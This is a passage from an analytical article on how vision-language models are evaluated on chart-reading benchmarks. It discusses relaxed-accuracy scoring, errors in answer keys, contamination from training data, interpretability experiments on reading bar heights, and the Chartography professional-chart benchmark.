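| Synthetic line | 93.7 | 86.4 | 71.2 | 25.2 |
| Synthetic bar | 90.1 | 84.1 | 70.1 | 22.4 |
| Synthetic radar | 84.0 | 26.9 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| Real-world line | 65.2 | 60.9 | 47.0 | 27.0 |
| Real-world bar | 80.4 | 63.4 | 53.6 | 15.2 |
| All charts | 78.6 | 66.3 | 55.3 | 21.7 |

The models had far more trouble than people did with radar charts, which plot values along spokes that run out from a centre. But on real-world line charts, Qwen came within five points of the human score.

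Zhang and colleagues conclude that models mainly recognise printed text in charts and do little visual reasoning. The scores only partly support this, because CRBench has no version of its charts with data labels, so nobody can tell how much of the difficulty comes from the missing labels and how much from crowded designs or the strict 2% rule. Zhang and colleagues justify that rule by reporting that people's estimates consistently fall within 2%, yet in their own results about one in five fell outside that range.

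GPT-4o scored 42% on ChartMuseum, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, scored 27%. On CRBench, however, Qwen scored three times as high as GPT-4o. Reading a precise value off an axis is evidently a different skill from finding the right line or comparing shapes, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't help with the estimates. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to explain its steps, its score fell from 66.3% to 60.7%. They then trained the model specifically to estimate values through step-by-step reasoning, which raised its score to 67.1%, less than a point above its direct answers before that training.

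### Perception or reasoning

A model that gets a chart question wrong may have misread the chart or reasoned badly from a correct reading. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the two steps separately in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*. They took pairs of values from ChartQA's data tables and wrote 1,077 test questions that asked for a comparison, a difference or a sum. For each question, each model had to report the two values from the image, solve the question with the correct values supplied as text, and answer directly from the image.

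Qwen3.5-9B reported both values correctly for 88.1% of the questions and solved 99.5% when it had the values, but only 65.6% of its answers were right when it answered directly and had to do both steps at once. For 72% of its wrong direct answers, it had done both steps correctly when they were tested separately. Across the five models in the study, this share ranged from 40% to 76%.

When the researchers gave Qwen's own reported values back to it as text, its accuracy rose to 90.6%. A wrong direct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't read the chart or can't subtract.

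The result depends on the kind of question. Among 443 questions that people wrote for ChartQA, failures to combine the two steps accounted for only 23% of the errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 13% of those by Molmo, another open model. The reported values also had to match the data table exactly, which is difficult to do by eye, so most of them were probably printed on the charts, and "seeing" may have meant little more than copying labels.

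#### Training on simple skills

*ChartProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) approached the same problem through training. It divided chart reading into three skills. Perception means judging the marks without any names or values, such as by counting bars or finding the tallest. Grounding means linking a name to its mark or giving the value of a named bar. Simple reasoning means doing a single calculation, such as finding a difference.

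They then trained three open models on questions about 1,000 synthetic bar charts, with answers computed from the code that drew the charts. The training covered perception alone or some combination of the skills, but never included complex questions. If multi-step reasoning were the only obstacle, this training should not have helped with complex questions.

After practising only perception, InternVL3.5-8B improved from 24.0% to 36.7% on complex questions about bar charts and from 26.0% to 40.9% on pie charts, which weren't in the training set. On a sample of ChartQA's bar charts, it improved from 76.9% to 83.7%. The training didn't change the model's image encoder, which converts pictures into numbers, so the encoder's output must already have contained information about the bars that the rest of the model didn't use well.

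The gains for the other models are harder to interpret because of the scoring. Khoshnoodi and Bargal scored complex questions and ChartQA by how closely a reply's spelling resembled the stored answer, so a correct answer inside a long sentence lost most of its credit. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 39.7% on the ChartQA bar charts. Wang, Dong and colleagues, who used ChartQA's normal scoring rule and asked for concise answers, measured 86.7% for the same model on the full test set. Much of the model's rise to 71.7% after perception training therefore probably came from learning to reply briefly.

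LLaVA-1.6, an older model, started at 0.3% on the perception questions for bar charts. Some of these questions offer only two answers, so random guesses in the right format would have scored much higher. A failure to answer in the expected form is at least as likely an explanation as Khoshnoodi and Bargal's view that LLaVA could hardly see the chart. They do acknowledge that practice with short answers probably inflated the benefit of simple-reasoning training on ChartQA.

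InternVL's improvement is the study's best evidence that weak perception limits a model's answers to complex questions. Together with the ChartMuseum errors, it suggests that training models more on reasoning alone would leave many mistakes uncorrected. However, the experiment by Wang, Dong and colleagues shows that a model can have all the information it needs from the chart and still fail to use it in a direct answer.

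### How two models read the height of a bar

These scores don't show what happens inside a model when it reads a bar. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (September 2026), Niu, Zhu and Che traced this process in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. They drew 500 plain vertical bar charts and asked for the exact value of each of the 5,932 bars. The names in the charts were made-up words, so the models couldn't know any of the statistics beforehand.

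Both models got about 97% of the values right. To see which parts of the image the models used, Niu and colleagues made pairs of charts that differed in one respect. For example, a bar might stand at 10 in the original chart and 15 in the altered one.

As a model processes an image, it represents each small region by a list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the model on the altered chart but replaced the activations for one region with those from the original. If that region held the information about height, the model should now lean back from 15 towards 10. They measured the effect as

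R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered),

where M is the log-probability of the original answer (10) minus that of the altered answer (15). R is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original preference.

Replacing the strip at the top of the bar, where the two charts differed, gave an average R of 0.78 for Qwen and 0.94 for InternVL. Replacing the rest of the bar gave only 0.33 and 0.49, although that region was about twice as large. Both models thus relied mainly on the end of the bar, where a person would also look.

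Niu and colleagues next tested whether the models combined a bar's height with the scale of the axis. Suppose a bar reads 10. In a second chart, the bar is one tick taller and reads 15. In a third, the bar has its original height but the axis numbers are doubled, so it reads 20. The researchers took the activations for the taller bar from the second chart and those for the axis from the third, and inserted both while the model read the first. The correct answer for that combination is 30, which isn't the answer for any of the three charts.

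InternVL preferred the combined answer to the other three candidates in 99.6% of 500 such cases, and Qwen did so in 90.8%. Copying a label, guessing or remembering a statistic couldn't produce this result. Both models had a working form of visual extraction that derived a number from a height and a scale.

The models read the axis less reliably than other parts of the chart. When only the scale changed between two charts, Qwen read both versions correctly in 72% of pairs and InternVL in 85%. When the height, legend or category names changed, both models did so in about 95%. The experiments that replaced activations used only charts that both models had read correctly, so they explain successful readings but not failures.

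Plain synthetic bars are among the easiest to read. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 97.6% of them exactly, but its answers were within 2% of the correct value for only 84% of CRBench's synthetic bar questions and 63% of its questions about real-world bar charts. It scored 19% on ChartMuseum's visual questions, which ask for comparisons and patterns instead of estimates. The tests differ too much to rank their difficulty precisely, but a model that can read an unlabelled bar on a clean chart may still fail most visual questions about the charts publishers print.

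## Answer keys and scoring rules

The third premise is that the answer key and the scoring rule are sound. Faults in either can lower a score, but they can also raise it, because a loose scoring rule gives credit for misreadings.

### Relaxed accuracy

ChartQA uses a rule called relaxed accuracy. If the stored answer is a number *t* and the model replies with a number *p*, the reply counts as correct when

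|*p* − *t*| / |*t*| ≤ 0.05.

Any other answer must match the stored text exactly.

Methani and colleagues introduced the rule in PlotQA because they considered an exact match too strict for answers with decimals. When Masry and colleagues adopted it for ChartQA, their stated reason was to allow for small errors in automatic data extraction. The systems of the time measured a chart's marks, and even a good one might record a bar of 40 as 39.2.

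Today's vision-language models answer directly from the image and can copy a printed value such as 40 without measuring anything, but the 5% margin is still used. *ChartAgent* (2025), a paper about a chart question-answering system, lists nine earlier papers that use the margin and adopts it too.

The margin is a percentage of the answer, so it depends on the size of the number and not on how hard the value is to read. In the bicycle chart, Aldby's figure for 2020 is printed above its bar, yet the rule allows an error of 2.6 points (5% of 52). Corley's bar for 2010 has no label, but the allowed error is only one point (5% of 20), a tenth of the gap between gridlines.

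Under this rule, a count can be off by one and still pass only if the stored answer is at least 20. One ChartQA question asks how many food items a bar chart shows, and the stored answer is 14, so a reply of 13 or 15 is off by 7% and fails. If the stored answer is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) puts a tiny constant in the denominator. In practice, this makes zero the only correct reply.

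### A printed value, an unlabelled bar and a year

If a chart prints 40% above a bar and a model answers 41.5%, the error is 1.5/40, or 3.75%, so the answer counts as correct even though the model only had to copy the label. An answer of 1,173 would also count as correct for the 1,137 cancer deaths in US state prisons, although two of its digits are swapped.

Now suppose the bar of 40 has no label, and the axis is so coarse that a careful reader can only get within 10% of the true value. Careful readings then fall between 36 and 44, but the rule accepts only 38 to 42. If the readings are spread evenly, half of them fail.

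Methani and colleagues tested human annotators on PlotQA. On questions about a single element of a chart, the annotators got every yes-or-no question right but only 87.6% of the open-ended questions, most of which have numeric answers. They were allowed the same 5% margin of error as the models.

The five per cent tolerance produces its oddest results with years. If the stored answer is 2015, the rule accepts every year from 1915 to 2115, because five per cent of 2015 is 100.75. The Pew chart about Brazil runs from 2010 to 2015, so a model asked for the year with the "most divergent opinions" could name any year on the chart and be marked correct.

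*EvoChart* (2024), which introduces another chart benchmark, gives a similar example in which 1995 would match 2008. How much this inflates ChartQA scores depends on how many stored answers are years and how often models get them wrong. Anyone with a model's saved replies could measure this by rescoring them with an exact match for years.

#### Years and percentages in current evaluations

Some current evaluations on ChartQA still make no exception for years. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding*, from September 2026, applies the 5% tolerance to numeric answers on ChartQA and mentions exact matching for years only for ChartQAPro. The documentation for the EvalScope benchmark toolkit mentions a tolerance for rounding differences but no special rule for years or percentages.

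A scoring program can mark a correct percentage wrong when it converts text to numbers. If it converts the reply "40%" to 0.4 but the answer key has 40, the relative error is 99% and the answer fails. *VisionThink* (2025) reports that lmms-eval, another toolkit, compares ChartQA answers as decimal numbers and that this has several limitations in practice.

Two teams can therefore publish different ChartQA scores for the same replies. Instructions to the model can prevent some of these mismatches. In the ChartQAPro prompts, Masry and colleagues tell models to leave out units, but to copy words or letters such as "million" or "B" exactly as the chart shows them.

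### Different rules for different answers

One remedy is to apply the margin only where a reader has to estimate. *EvoChart* labels each question "Strict" or "Flex". Strict questions have a definite answer, such as a printed value, and allow no error, while Flex questions ask for an estimate and keep the 5% margin. This deals with the printed 40% and the year, but it still applies the same margin to finely and coarsely ruled axes.

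ChartQAPro's rule depends on the type of answer instead:

- Multiple-choice and fact-checking answers must match exactly.
- Years must match exactly.
- Other numbers have the usual 5% margin, even if the chart prints them.
- Other text gets a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the stored answer.

The data file has to flag the years, because a program can't distinguish the year 2015 from 2015 households by the digits alone.

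The text score is called ANLS, for average normalized Levenshtein similarity. The Levenshtein distance *d* between two pieces of text is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The similarity is

1 − *d* / (length of the longer text).

In the usual version, similarities below one half count as zero. If a question has several accepted answers, the score is the highest similarity, as *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) explains.

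Masry and colleagues chose ANLS to give credit for nearly correct words. If the key is "Female", the answer "Females" differs by one letter out of seven, so it scores 6/7, or 0.86, instead of the 0 it would get under ChartQA's exact match.

ChartQAPro gives text answers partial credit for similar spelling, even when the meaning differs. "North Korea" and "South Korea" differ by two of eleven characters, so a model that names the wrong country gets 0.82 of a point. A model that answers "US" when the answer key has "United States" gets zero, although the two mean the same thing. The overall score averages this partial credit, so it isn't exactly the share of questions a model got right.

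ChartQAPro's formula scores a list by comparing each item in the reply with the item in the same position in the key, then averaging the results. If a question asks which towns were above 40% in 2020 and the key lists "Aldby, Corley", the correct reply "Corley, Aldby" scores zero.

### Questions that need no margin, and models as judges

ChartMuseum needs no margin of error in its scoring because none of its questions require estimating a value. Excluding such questions makes the scoring cleaner and rewards comparing marks by eye, but it leaves out an ordinary part of chart reading, so a model that can't tell whether an unlabelled bar stands at 30 or 37 might lose no points.

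Because replies vary in wording, many newer benchmarks use a language model to judge whether a reply means the same as the stored answer. *Chartography* lists ChartMuseum and CharXiv among them. A judge can accept "US" for "United States" and reject "South Korea" for "North Korea", but it also makes mistakes, and some judges favour longer replies.

Scores depend heavily on the judge's instructions. *ChartMind* (2025) prints a prompt under which the judge awards a point if the key data in a reply is "mostly consistent" with the reference answer or the chart. A strict judge and a lenient one could both follow that instruction and give quite different scores.

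In *Chartography*, the judge gets the question, the stored answer and the model's reply, but not the chart, so it can't replace the expert's reading with its own. It grades only the last answer the model commits to, and every part of a multi-part answer must be right.

One question asks for the three directions in which strong winds blew longest. The answer is south, south-southwest and west, and a model that got only the first two right scored zero. ChartQAPro's list formula would have given it at least two-thirds of a point.

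*Chartography* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and also tests it, so the model grades its own answers. The precise instructions leave little room for favouritism, but a second judge would have been a useful check.

*ChartAgent* uses a model to put the reply and the stored answer into the same format, for example by changing "seven" to 7, and then compares the numbers or text to decide whether they match. This solves the problem of wording but keeps the 5% margin. *ChartAgent* also tested other margins. The ten best systems scored higher as the margin widened, for example to 10% or 15%, but *ChartAgent*'s own system stayed first throughout.

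### Ranges set by an expert for each chart

*Chartography* replaces the general margin with ranges for individual questions. The expert who wrote a question decided how precisely a professional could read that chart, and three other experts checked the range. Of the 100 answers, 51 have at least one range, 25 are exact numbers and 24 are names, sets or rankings.

The accepted ranges differ a good deal from a flat 5% tolerance. For an engineering chart with an answer of 30 feet, the range is 29 to 31, about 3% either way. For a chart of metal alloys with an answer of 350 °C, it is 330 to 370, nearly 6% either way. For a wind-speed map with an answer of 150 miles per hour, the range is 140 to 150, whereas the 5% rule would accept 142.5 to 157.5.

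Here is how the five benchmarks would treat three inexact replies if the judges followed their keys strictly. The unlabelled bar is the one whose value a careful reader can estimate only as between 36 and 44.

| Benchmark | Printed 40, reply 41.5 | Unlabelled bar of 40, reply 43 | Year 2015, reply 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| EvoChart-QA | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
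| ChartQAPro | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| ChartMuseum | Wrong | Not asked | Wrong |
| Chartography | Wrong | Correct if the expert sets the range at 36–44 | Wrong |

Only the expert range gives the sensible result in all three cases, but it is expensive because each question needs four specialists. It also depends on the specialists setting the range correctly.

#### The growth chart

One *Chartography* question asks for the 50th-percentile height of a four-year-old girl, to the nearest half centimetre, using a growth chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The paper gives the answer as 101.0 cm, but a blog post about the benchmark by Surge AI, the company that made it, gives 100.5 cm. Both accept answers from 100 to 101 cm.

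The blog and the paper accept the same range of answers, so their disagreement doesn't change any scores, but it casts doubt on the range. *Chartography* describes such a chart as readable to within half a centimetre. That margin gives exactly the accepted range of 100 to 101 around the blog's reading of 100.5, but 100.5 to 101.5 around the paper's 101.0. One model followed the correct curve and answered 101.5, which was marked wrong. If 101.0 is the best reading, that answer was within the margin and should have been marked correct.

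Under the 5% rule, any answer from about 96 to 106 cm would pass. A child of that age normally grows less than ten centimetres in a year, so a general margin would be nearly useless here. The narrow range suits the chart much better, but it also means that a difference of half a centimetre in the key can determine whether an answer is right.

### How the keys were checked

ChartQA's crowdworkers had an exact agreement rate of 61.04%. This understates how often they agreed, because some mismatches were only differences in form, such as "3$" and "3 dollars", or 86.33 and 86.3. Masry and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 questions, allowing for typing errors and differences in wording, and found 78.55% agreement.

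The 78.55% agreement suggests that each worker was right about 89% of the time, if two workers made mistakes independently and never made the same one (0.886 × 0.886 ≈ 0.785). The remaining 21% is not the error rate of the key, because the researchers reviewed the mismatches.

Errors could still have entered the key. If two workers misread a bar in the same way, their matching answers went straight into the key. The researchers settled about 3,700 mismatches and may have chosen wrongly in some. Some questions, like the one about divergent opinions in Brazil, also have more than one defensible answer.

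A hand check found 86.64% of the generated questions valid. Without the later cleaning, even a perfect reader would have lost roughly 13 points on that half of the test set. The cleaning must have removed many of the flaws, but Masry and colleagues give no error rate for the cleaned questions.

Initial agreement on ChartQAPro's answers was 66.17%, lower than ChartQA's, although the people answering were researchers with experience of charts. The questions were harder, and the models that helped draft them sometimes supplied wrong answers. For estimated values, the reviewers counted only differences of less than 1% as agreement, while models are allowed 5%. The reviewers also discussed every disagreement, so the lower initial figure doesn't mean that the finished key is worse than ChartQA's.

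### Looking for errors in the finished keys

No published audit seems to measure the share of wrong answers in the ChartQA or CharXiv answer key. *Chartography* attributes many of the remaining errors on older chart benchmarks to faulty keys but gives no count. Surge AI is more cautious in its blog post, writing only that many of the misses "appear to" come from the keys. The company was introducing a rival benchmark at the time, so the claim needs evidence beyond the company's own statement.

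The other evidence is indirect. When Joshi and colleagues built DatBench, they removed a few hundred flawed chart questions, but that total covers four datasets. *ChartREG++* (2026) reports two kinds of error in ChartLens-ChartQA, a dataset derived from ChartQA in which the answers are locations on the chart. For some line charts, the stored locations were wrong for the question. Some questions mentioned things the chart didn't show, such as Welsh GDP. The wrong locations are in the derived dataset, so they aren't evidence of errors in ChartQA's own answer key.

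*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) searched a long-document benchmark's answer key for errors by examining questions that one system had answered confidently but, according to the key, incorrectly. This is an efficient way to find errors, but the paper acknowledges that it can't give an error rate for the whole key. It also can't detect a wrong stored answer that the system happened to match. In about 95 further cases, a capable system disagreed with the key and the paper couldn't prove which was right.

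Estimating an answer key's error rate requires a random sample. If someone checked 300 random questions from ChartQA's 2,500-question test set and found 15 wrong answers in the key, the error rate for the whole key would probably be between 3% and 8%. This would be a small job considering how many developers have used the test set.

### What a 5% error rate would do

If 125 of ChartQA's 2,500 stored answers (5%) were wrong, a model that read every chart perfectly would score 95%. A model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

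Let *a* be the share of sound questions a model answers correctly, and *m* the share of faulty ones on which it matches the wrong stored answer. Its score is

0.95*a* + 0.05*m*.

For a model that scores 92%, *a* could be anywhere from 91.6%, if it matches all the wrong answers, to 96.8%, if it matches none. Two models can also end up in the wrong order:

| Model | Sound questions correct | Wrong stored answers matched | Score |
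|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% | 90.25% |
| B | 92% | 80% | 91.40% |

Model A reads charts better, but model B scores higher because it matches many of the wrong answers in the answer key. B may have learned those answers in training. It could also be making the same mistakes as the annotators, but that is less plausible when it matches so many.

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and two models match those wrong answers equally often, the models keep their order and the gap between their scores shrinks by only a twentieth. Faulty keys therefore have little effect on a comparison between a model that scores 60% and one that scores 80%. Above 90%, where the best models may be a point or two apart, a modest difference in how often they match the wrong answers can decide the ranking.

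Faulty keys also make a model's remaining errors a poor guide to what it can't do. A model that scores 93% has 175 answers marked wrong. If it matched none of the 125 faulty keys, only 50 of those answers would be its own mistakes, and a researcher who studied all 175 would spend most of the time on the annotators' errors.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. With 2,500 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of 0.6 points, or a margin of about ±1.2 points. *DAVE* (2025), a paper about an image encoder, reports standard errors of 0.76 to 0.99 points for four models on ChartQA, consistent with their somewhat lower scores. A larger test set would reduce the standard error, but if 5% of the new answers were wrong too, a perfect reader would still score 95%.

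## Rising scores and charts seen in training

In 2022, the best system in the ChartQA paper answered 45.5% of the test questions correctly. Two years later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5%. Models may have become much better at reading charts. They may also have trained on ChartQA's charts, or on charts similar enough to make the test easier. The fourth premise, that a model has not learned the charts in training, matters more as scores rise, because a few points gained from memory can then decide which model scores highest.

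### Scores from 2022 to 2026

MatCha, a chart model from 2022, scored 64.2% on ChartQA, and by 2024 the best models scored about 90%. Scores have hardly changed since. Tang and colleagues measured 87.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and Wang, Dong and colleagues measured 86.7% for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B in 2026. *Chartography* puts the leading models of July 2026 at "88–90%+". Prompts and scoring programs differ between these reports, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, three points below that of an earlier Claude model, doesn't mean that it reads charts less well.

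Easy lookups can't explain the whole rise. VisionTaPas, which scored 45.5% overall, got only 29.6% of the human-written questions right. A model that scores 90% overall must get at least 80% of the human-written questions right, even if it answers every generated question correctly.

ChartQA is now close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too near the maximum for a benchmark to distinguish them. A model that scores 90% is marked wrong on about 250 questions, an unknown number of which have errors in the answer key. Some developers have moved on to harder tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Chartography was the only chart benchmark among the card's four main tests of image understanding.

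The newer benchmarks have followed a similar course. The July 2026 figures below come from *Chartography*, which doesn't name the models behind them.

| Benchmark | Early leader | Its score, % | Best in July 2026, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | GPT-4o (2024) | 84.5 descriptive, 47.1 reasoning | 93 |
| ChartMuseum | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 63.0 | 86 |
| ChartQAPro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025) | 55.8 | 72 |

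Mercor, a company that keeps a CharXiv leaderboard, listed a still higher best score of 95.3% in August 2026. Its version has 5,000 questions, which would be consistent with 1,000 charts with four descriptive questions and one reasoning question each. If so, and if the score is a plain average, a model that answered every descriptive question correctly would need only 76.5% on the reasoning questions to reach 95.3%. That would be 29 points above GPT-4o's 2024 reasoning score.

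The same arithmetic works for ChartMuseum, where 510 of the 1,000 test questions require visual reasoning. A model that scores 86% must have answered at least 370 of these correctly, or 73%, even if it got every other question right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 53% of them in 2025, so the best models have gained at least 19 points on questions that can seldom be answered from the printed text alone.

ChartQAPro is the exception to the claim by Surge AI, the company behind Chartography, that existing benchmarks are "nearing saturation". Its best score is 72%, which leaves plenty of room to tell models apart. Some of the remaining 28% may be due to errors in the answer key or in the scoring of lists and synonyms.

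### How training can raise a score

ChartQA includes 28,299 training questions for fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task. Because the team split the dataset at random, the training charts come from the same publishers as the test charts, and the same pool of crowdworkers wrote questions about both. A model fine-tuned on these questions learns that Statista prints the value above the bar and that answers are usually a word or a number. It also learns phrases like "the light blue bar furthest to the right". These are real skills, but they help more on this test than on charts in general.

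About 74% of the training questions are generated, and most of those are lookups. Training on that mix may partly explain why MatCha did so much better on the generated half of the test, though those questions are also easier. There is better evidence of a training effect from SPHINX V2, the open model whose score fell by more than half on new questions that Wang and colleagues wrote about the same charts.

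A developer can also train on charts from ChartQA's publishers without using its training questions. UniChart (2023) and ChartInstruct (2024), chart-specific models from teams that included Masry and Hoque, were trained on large collections of charts gathered partly from the websites ChartQA had used. Later chart models used similar collections. A developer can remove every ChartQA test image from such a collection, but this doesn't remove the overlap in data. Statista may have published the same series a year later with one more bar, and Pew reports its main results in articles and tables as well as charts.

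Finally, anyone can download ChartQA's images, questions and answers from the web, and so can a crawler that collects training data, even if the developer doesn't intend to train on them. A model that has seen a question with its answer many times could repeat the answer without working it out.

All three kinds of exposure raise the benchmark score, but they help with different questions. Fine-tuning should also help with new Statista charts, as long as the questions resemble ChartQA's. Exposure to a publisher's statistics helps only with questions about those statistics, and leaked answers help only with the leaked questions. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which of these has happened, if any.

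### Chart-specific models on ChartQAPro

Chart-specific models all scored below 14% on ChartQAPro, which has different charts and questions from ChartQA, while Qwen2-VL-7B, a general-purpose model of modest size, scored 37%. This gap would be expected if the chart-specific models owed much of their success on ChartQA to familiarity with its publishers and question style.

Unfamiliar charts are only one explanation. ChartQAPro includes conversations, true-or-false claims and multiple-choice questions, and a model trained to answer one short question at a time may not follow the instructions. Many chart-specific models are also built on older, smaller language models, which are worse at reasoning over several steps. Crowded dashboards may be hard for an image encoder that accepts only small pictures.

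A program that ignored the chart and replied "unanswerable" to every question would score about 19% on ChartQAPro, more than any of the chart-specific models. This suggests that the format has a large effect on the models' scores, which therefore don't measure how well they read unfamiliar charts. One could test that by giving the models new charts from publishers outside ChartQA, with questions in ChartQA's style, and measuring how far their scores fall.

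### Telling memory from reading

Removing the image is the easiest way to check for memorized answers. DatBench found that 27 small models could answer almost none of ChartQA's questions without it, which is evidence against the idea that models have memorized the questions and answers as text. But the image itself could still trigger a memory. The question "What is the peak value of the orange line?" doesn't identify a chart, but a model that recognizes Pew's chart of Brazil's economy might recall that the answer is 87. Larger models also tend to memorize more than the small ones DatBench tested.

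Changing the numbers in a chart avoids this problem. Suppose Corley's orange bar and its printed label are changed from 44 to 51, and everything else stays the same. A model that answers 51 has used the image, while one that answers 44 has probably remembered the original. Any other answer suggests a misreading. The change has to be large enough for the scoring rule to separate the old answer from the new one. ChartQA's 5% margin accepts 41.8 to 46.2 for a stored answer of 44, so changing the bar to 46 would be too small a change.

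Few published experiments have exactly this form. *Chartographer* comes close, since it changes the data and keeps the design. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did the reverse, redrawing ChartQA's charts with the same data, so the old answers stayed correct. If a model had memorized those answers as text, redrawing the charts would not have lowered its score. The drop they found therefore suggests that models depended on the image, but it could have come from harder designs or from the loss of familiar pictures.

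New questions help too, because a model can't have memorized answers to questions that hadn't been written when it was trained. The closed models of 2024 did about as well on Wang and colleagues' new questions and new charts as on the originals, so memorized answers can't have been the main source of their high scores. But each set had only 174 questions, so chance could hide a difference of several points, and a benefit of that size from memorization is enough to reorder the top of the ChartQA table.

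A stricter test could use newly published charts, since Pew, the OECD and Our World in Data keep releasing them in much the same designs as before. A researcher could have the same people write 1,000 questions about charts published before a model's training data ends and 1,000 about charts published afterwards, following the same instructions. For a model that scores about 90%, a gap of more than 2.6 percentage points between the two sets would be hard to attribute to chance. The two sets would have to match in chart type and in the share of bars with data labels. The questions should also avoid values that hardly change from year to year, since a model could guess a new figure from an old one.

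This kind of test also has to be repeated with new charts once a later model's training data includes the current ones, and publishing the questions makes that more likely.

### Charts that professionals use

Models score near the ceiling on ChartQA. Surge AI launched *Chartography* in July 2026 to test whether the improvement extends to charts that the publishers ChartQA draws on would never print. It has 100 questions about 100 charts, each from someone who uses such charts at work.

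The charts include survival curves, which show the share of a group of patients still alive over time. Wind roses use spokes around a centre to show how often and how hard the wind blew from each direction. Candlestick charts show a share's opening, closing, highest and lowest price for each day. Other tasks use flow diagrams, contour maps, three-dimensional surfaces and the charts engineers use to size pipes. Fourteen of the tasks come from manufacturing and supply chains, ten from finance and ten from healthcare. Most of the others come from science and engineering.

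The question writers had to choose a chart, write a question of the kind they answer in their own work, and list every value they read and every calculation they made. Surge ran two trial rounds of 25 submissions and tightened the instructions when some questions were too open-ended. Three other experts then checked each task. A question may assume knowledge of a formula or a convention, but it can't require data from outside the chart, and nobody should be able to answer it from the wording alone.

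Surge tested 18 models from eight developers. Twelve of them ran at both a default setting and a higher reasoning setting, which makes 30 configurations. Each configuration got every task 20 times, with the picture and the question but no tools, so it couldn't crop or enlarge the image. The score is the share of all 2,000 attempts that were right. These are some of the results:

| Model and setting | Score, % |
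|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.9 |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum reasoning | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.5, default | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum reasoning | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 9.0 |

Having seen the charts before evidently did not help the models much. Of the 100 charts, 81 came from the web, including 15 from Wikimedia sites and six from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so many had probably been in the models' training data, although the questions were new. The other 19 charts were drawn for the benchmark. The published files mark which charts belong to each group, so anyone could compare scores on the two, but with only 19 charts in one group, the comparison would detect only a very large difference.

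#### What the models got wrong

*Chartography* groups the failures into a few kinds but doesn't count them. Some models overlooked thin or faint marks. In one flow diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. Other models found the right curve but misread its height, in one case by two gridlines. Three-dimensional surfaces produced some of the lowest scores, and no model used the gridlines projected on the plot's walls, which help people judge depth.

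Other mistakes involved unwritten rules. One task was to find the required width of a riprap apron (a bed of loose stone that stops water from a pipe washing away the soil) for a pipe 48 inches across. The chart has a curve for each pipe size, and the flow in the question is too small to fall on the 48-inch curve. An engineer would take the lowest value on that curve, 26 feet, and add the pipe's width of 4 feet to get 30. One model extended the curve beyond the plotted range and got 32. It then made up a formula that added three times the pipe's width, and answered 44.

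*Chartography* concludes that perception can be a bigger obstacle than reasoning, because a single misread value often spoiled an answer whose other steps were correct. The results with extra reasoning give this conclusion mixed support. Extra reasoning raised the score in 11 of the 12 pairs, by a median of 4.5 points, but in the transcripts longer reasoning often built on a wrong reading and never went back to the chart. GPT-5.4 is hard to reconcile with this conclusion, since its score more than doubled, from 14.1% to 29.6%. At least for that model, more reasoning could fix many of the failures at the default setting.

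### A hundred difficult tasks

Surge kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it in a meaningful way. This excluded tasks that all the tested models got right, however common they are at work. The best model of July 2026, which scored 45.0%, would therefore score higher on an unscreened set of the questions professionals ask about charts.

Screening can also exaggerate later progress. For example, if three models each solve 70% of 1,000 candidate tasks and their errors are independent, all three solve the same 343 tasks, which the screening removes. Each model solved 357 of the remaining 657, so it scores 54% on the finished benchmark. A fourth model that is equally good but was not used in the screening scores 70%, which appears as a gain of 16 points even though the models have not improved.

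Real models share many weaknesses (all of them failed on the flow diagram, for example), so the effect on Chartography is probably smaller than this. The difference depends on which models did the screening and how often they failed on the same tasks.

There is also more uncertainty in the score than the published margin of ±1.1 points suggests. That margin is narrower than the ±2.2 points one would get from 2,000 unrelated questions. It appears to measure how much the score would change if the same model answered the same 100 tasks again. Someone who wants to know how well the model reads professional charts in general has to allow for the choice of tasks as well. If a model either always solved a task or never did, the margin for 100 tasks drawn at random would be

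1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.098,

or about ±10 points. Models aren't quite that consistent. Working back from the ±1.1 gives a figure of around ±8.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the tasks were not drawn at random in any case.

The uncertainty is smaller when comparing two models, because both face the same tasks. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 is far too large to result from the selection of tasks. A gap of one or two points is about one or two tasks, so a slightly different set of tasks might reverse it.

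### Four months later

The July scores did not stand for long. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, lists these scores on Chartography without tools:

- Claude Fable 5.2: 73.4%
- Gemini 4 Carbon: 72.5%
- GPT-6 Astra: 71.0%
- Claude Opus 5.5: 64.4%
- Claude Fable 5.1: 44.8%

The top three models, from three different developers, are within 2.4 points of one another, so their order means little. Scores for the same model also vary slightly between tests. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 gives that model 42.6%, about two points lower than its score on the November page. The card gives Claude Fable 5 36.6%, while Surge had measured 34.8%.

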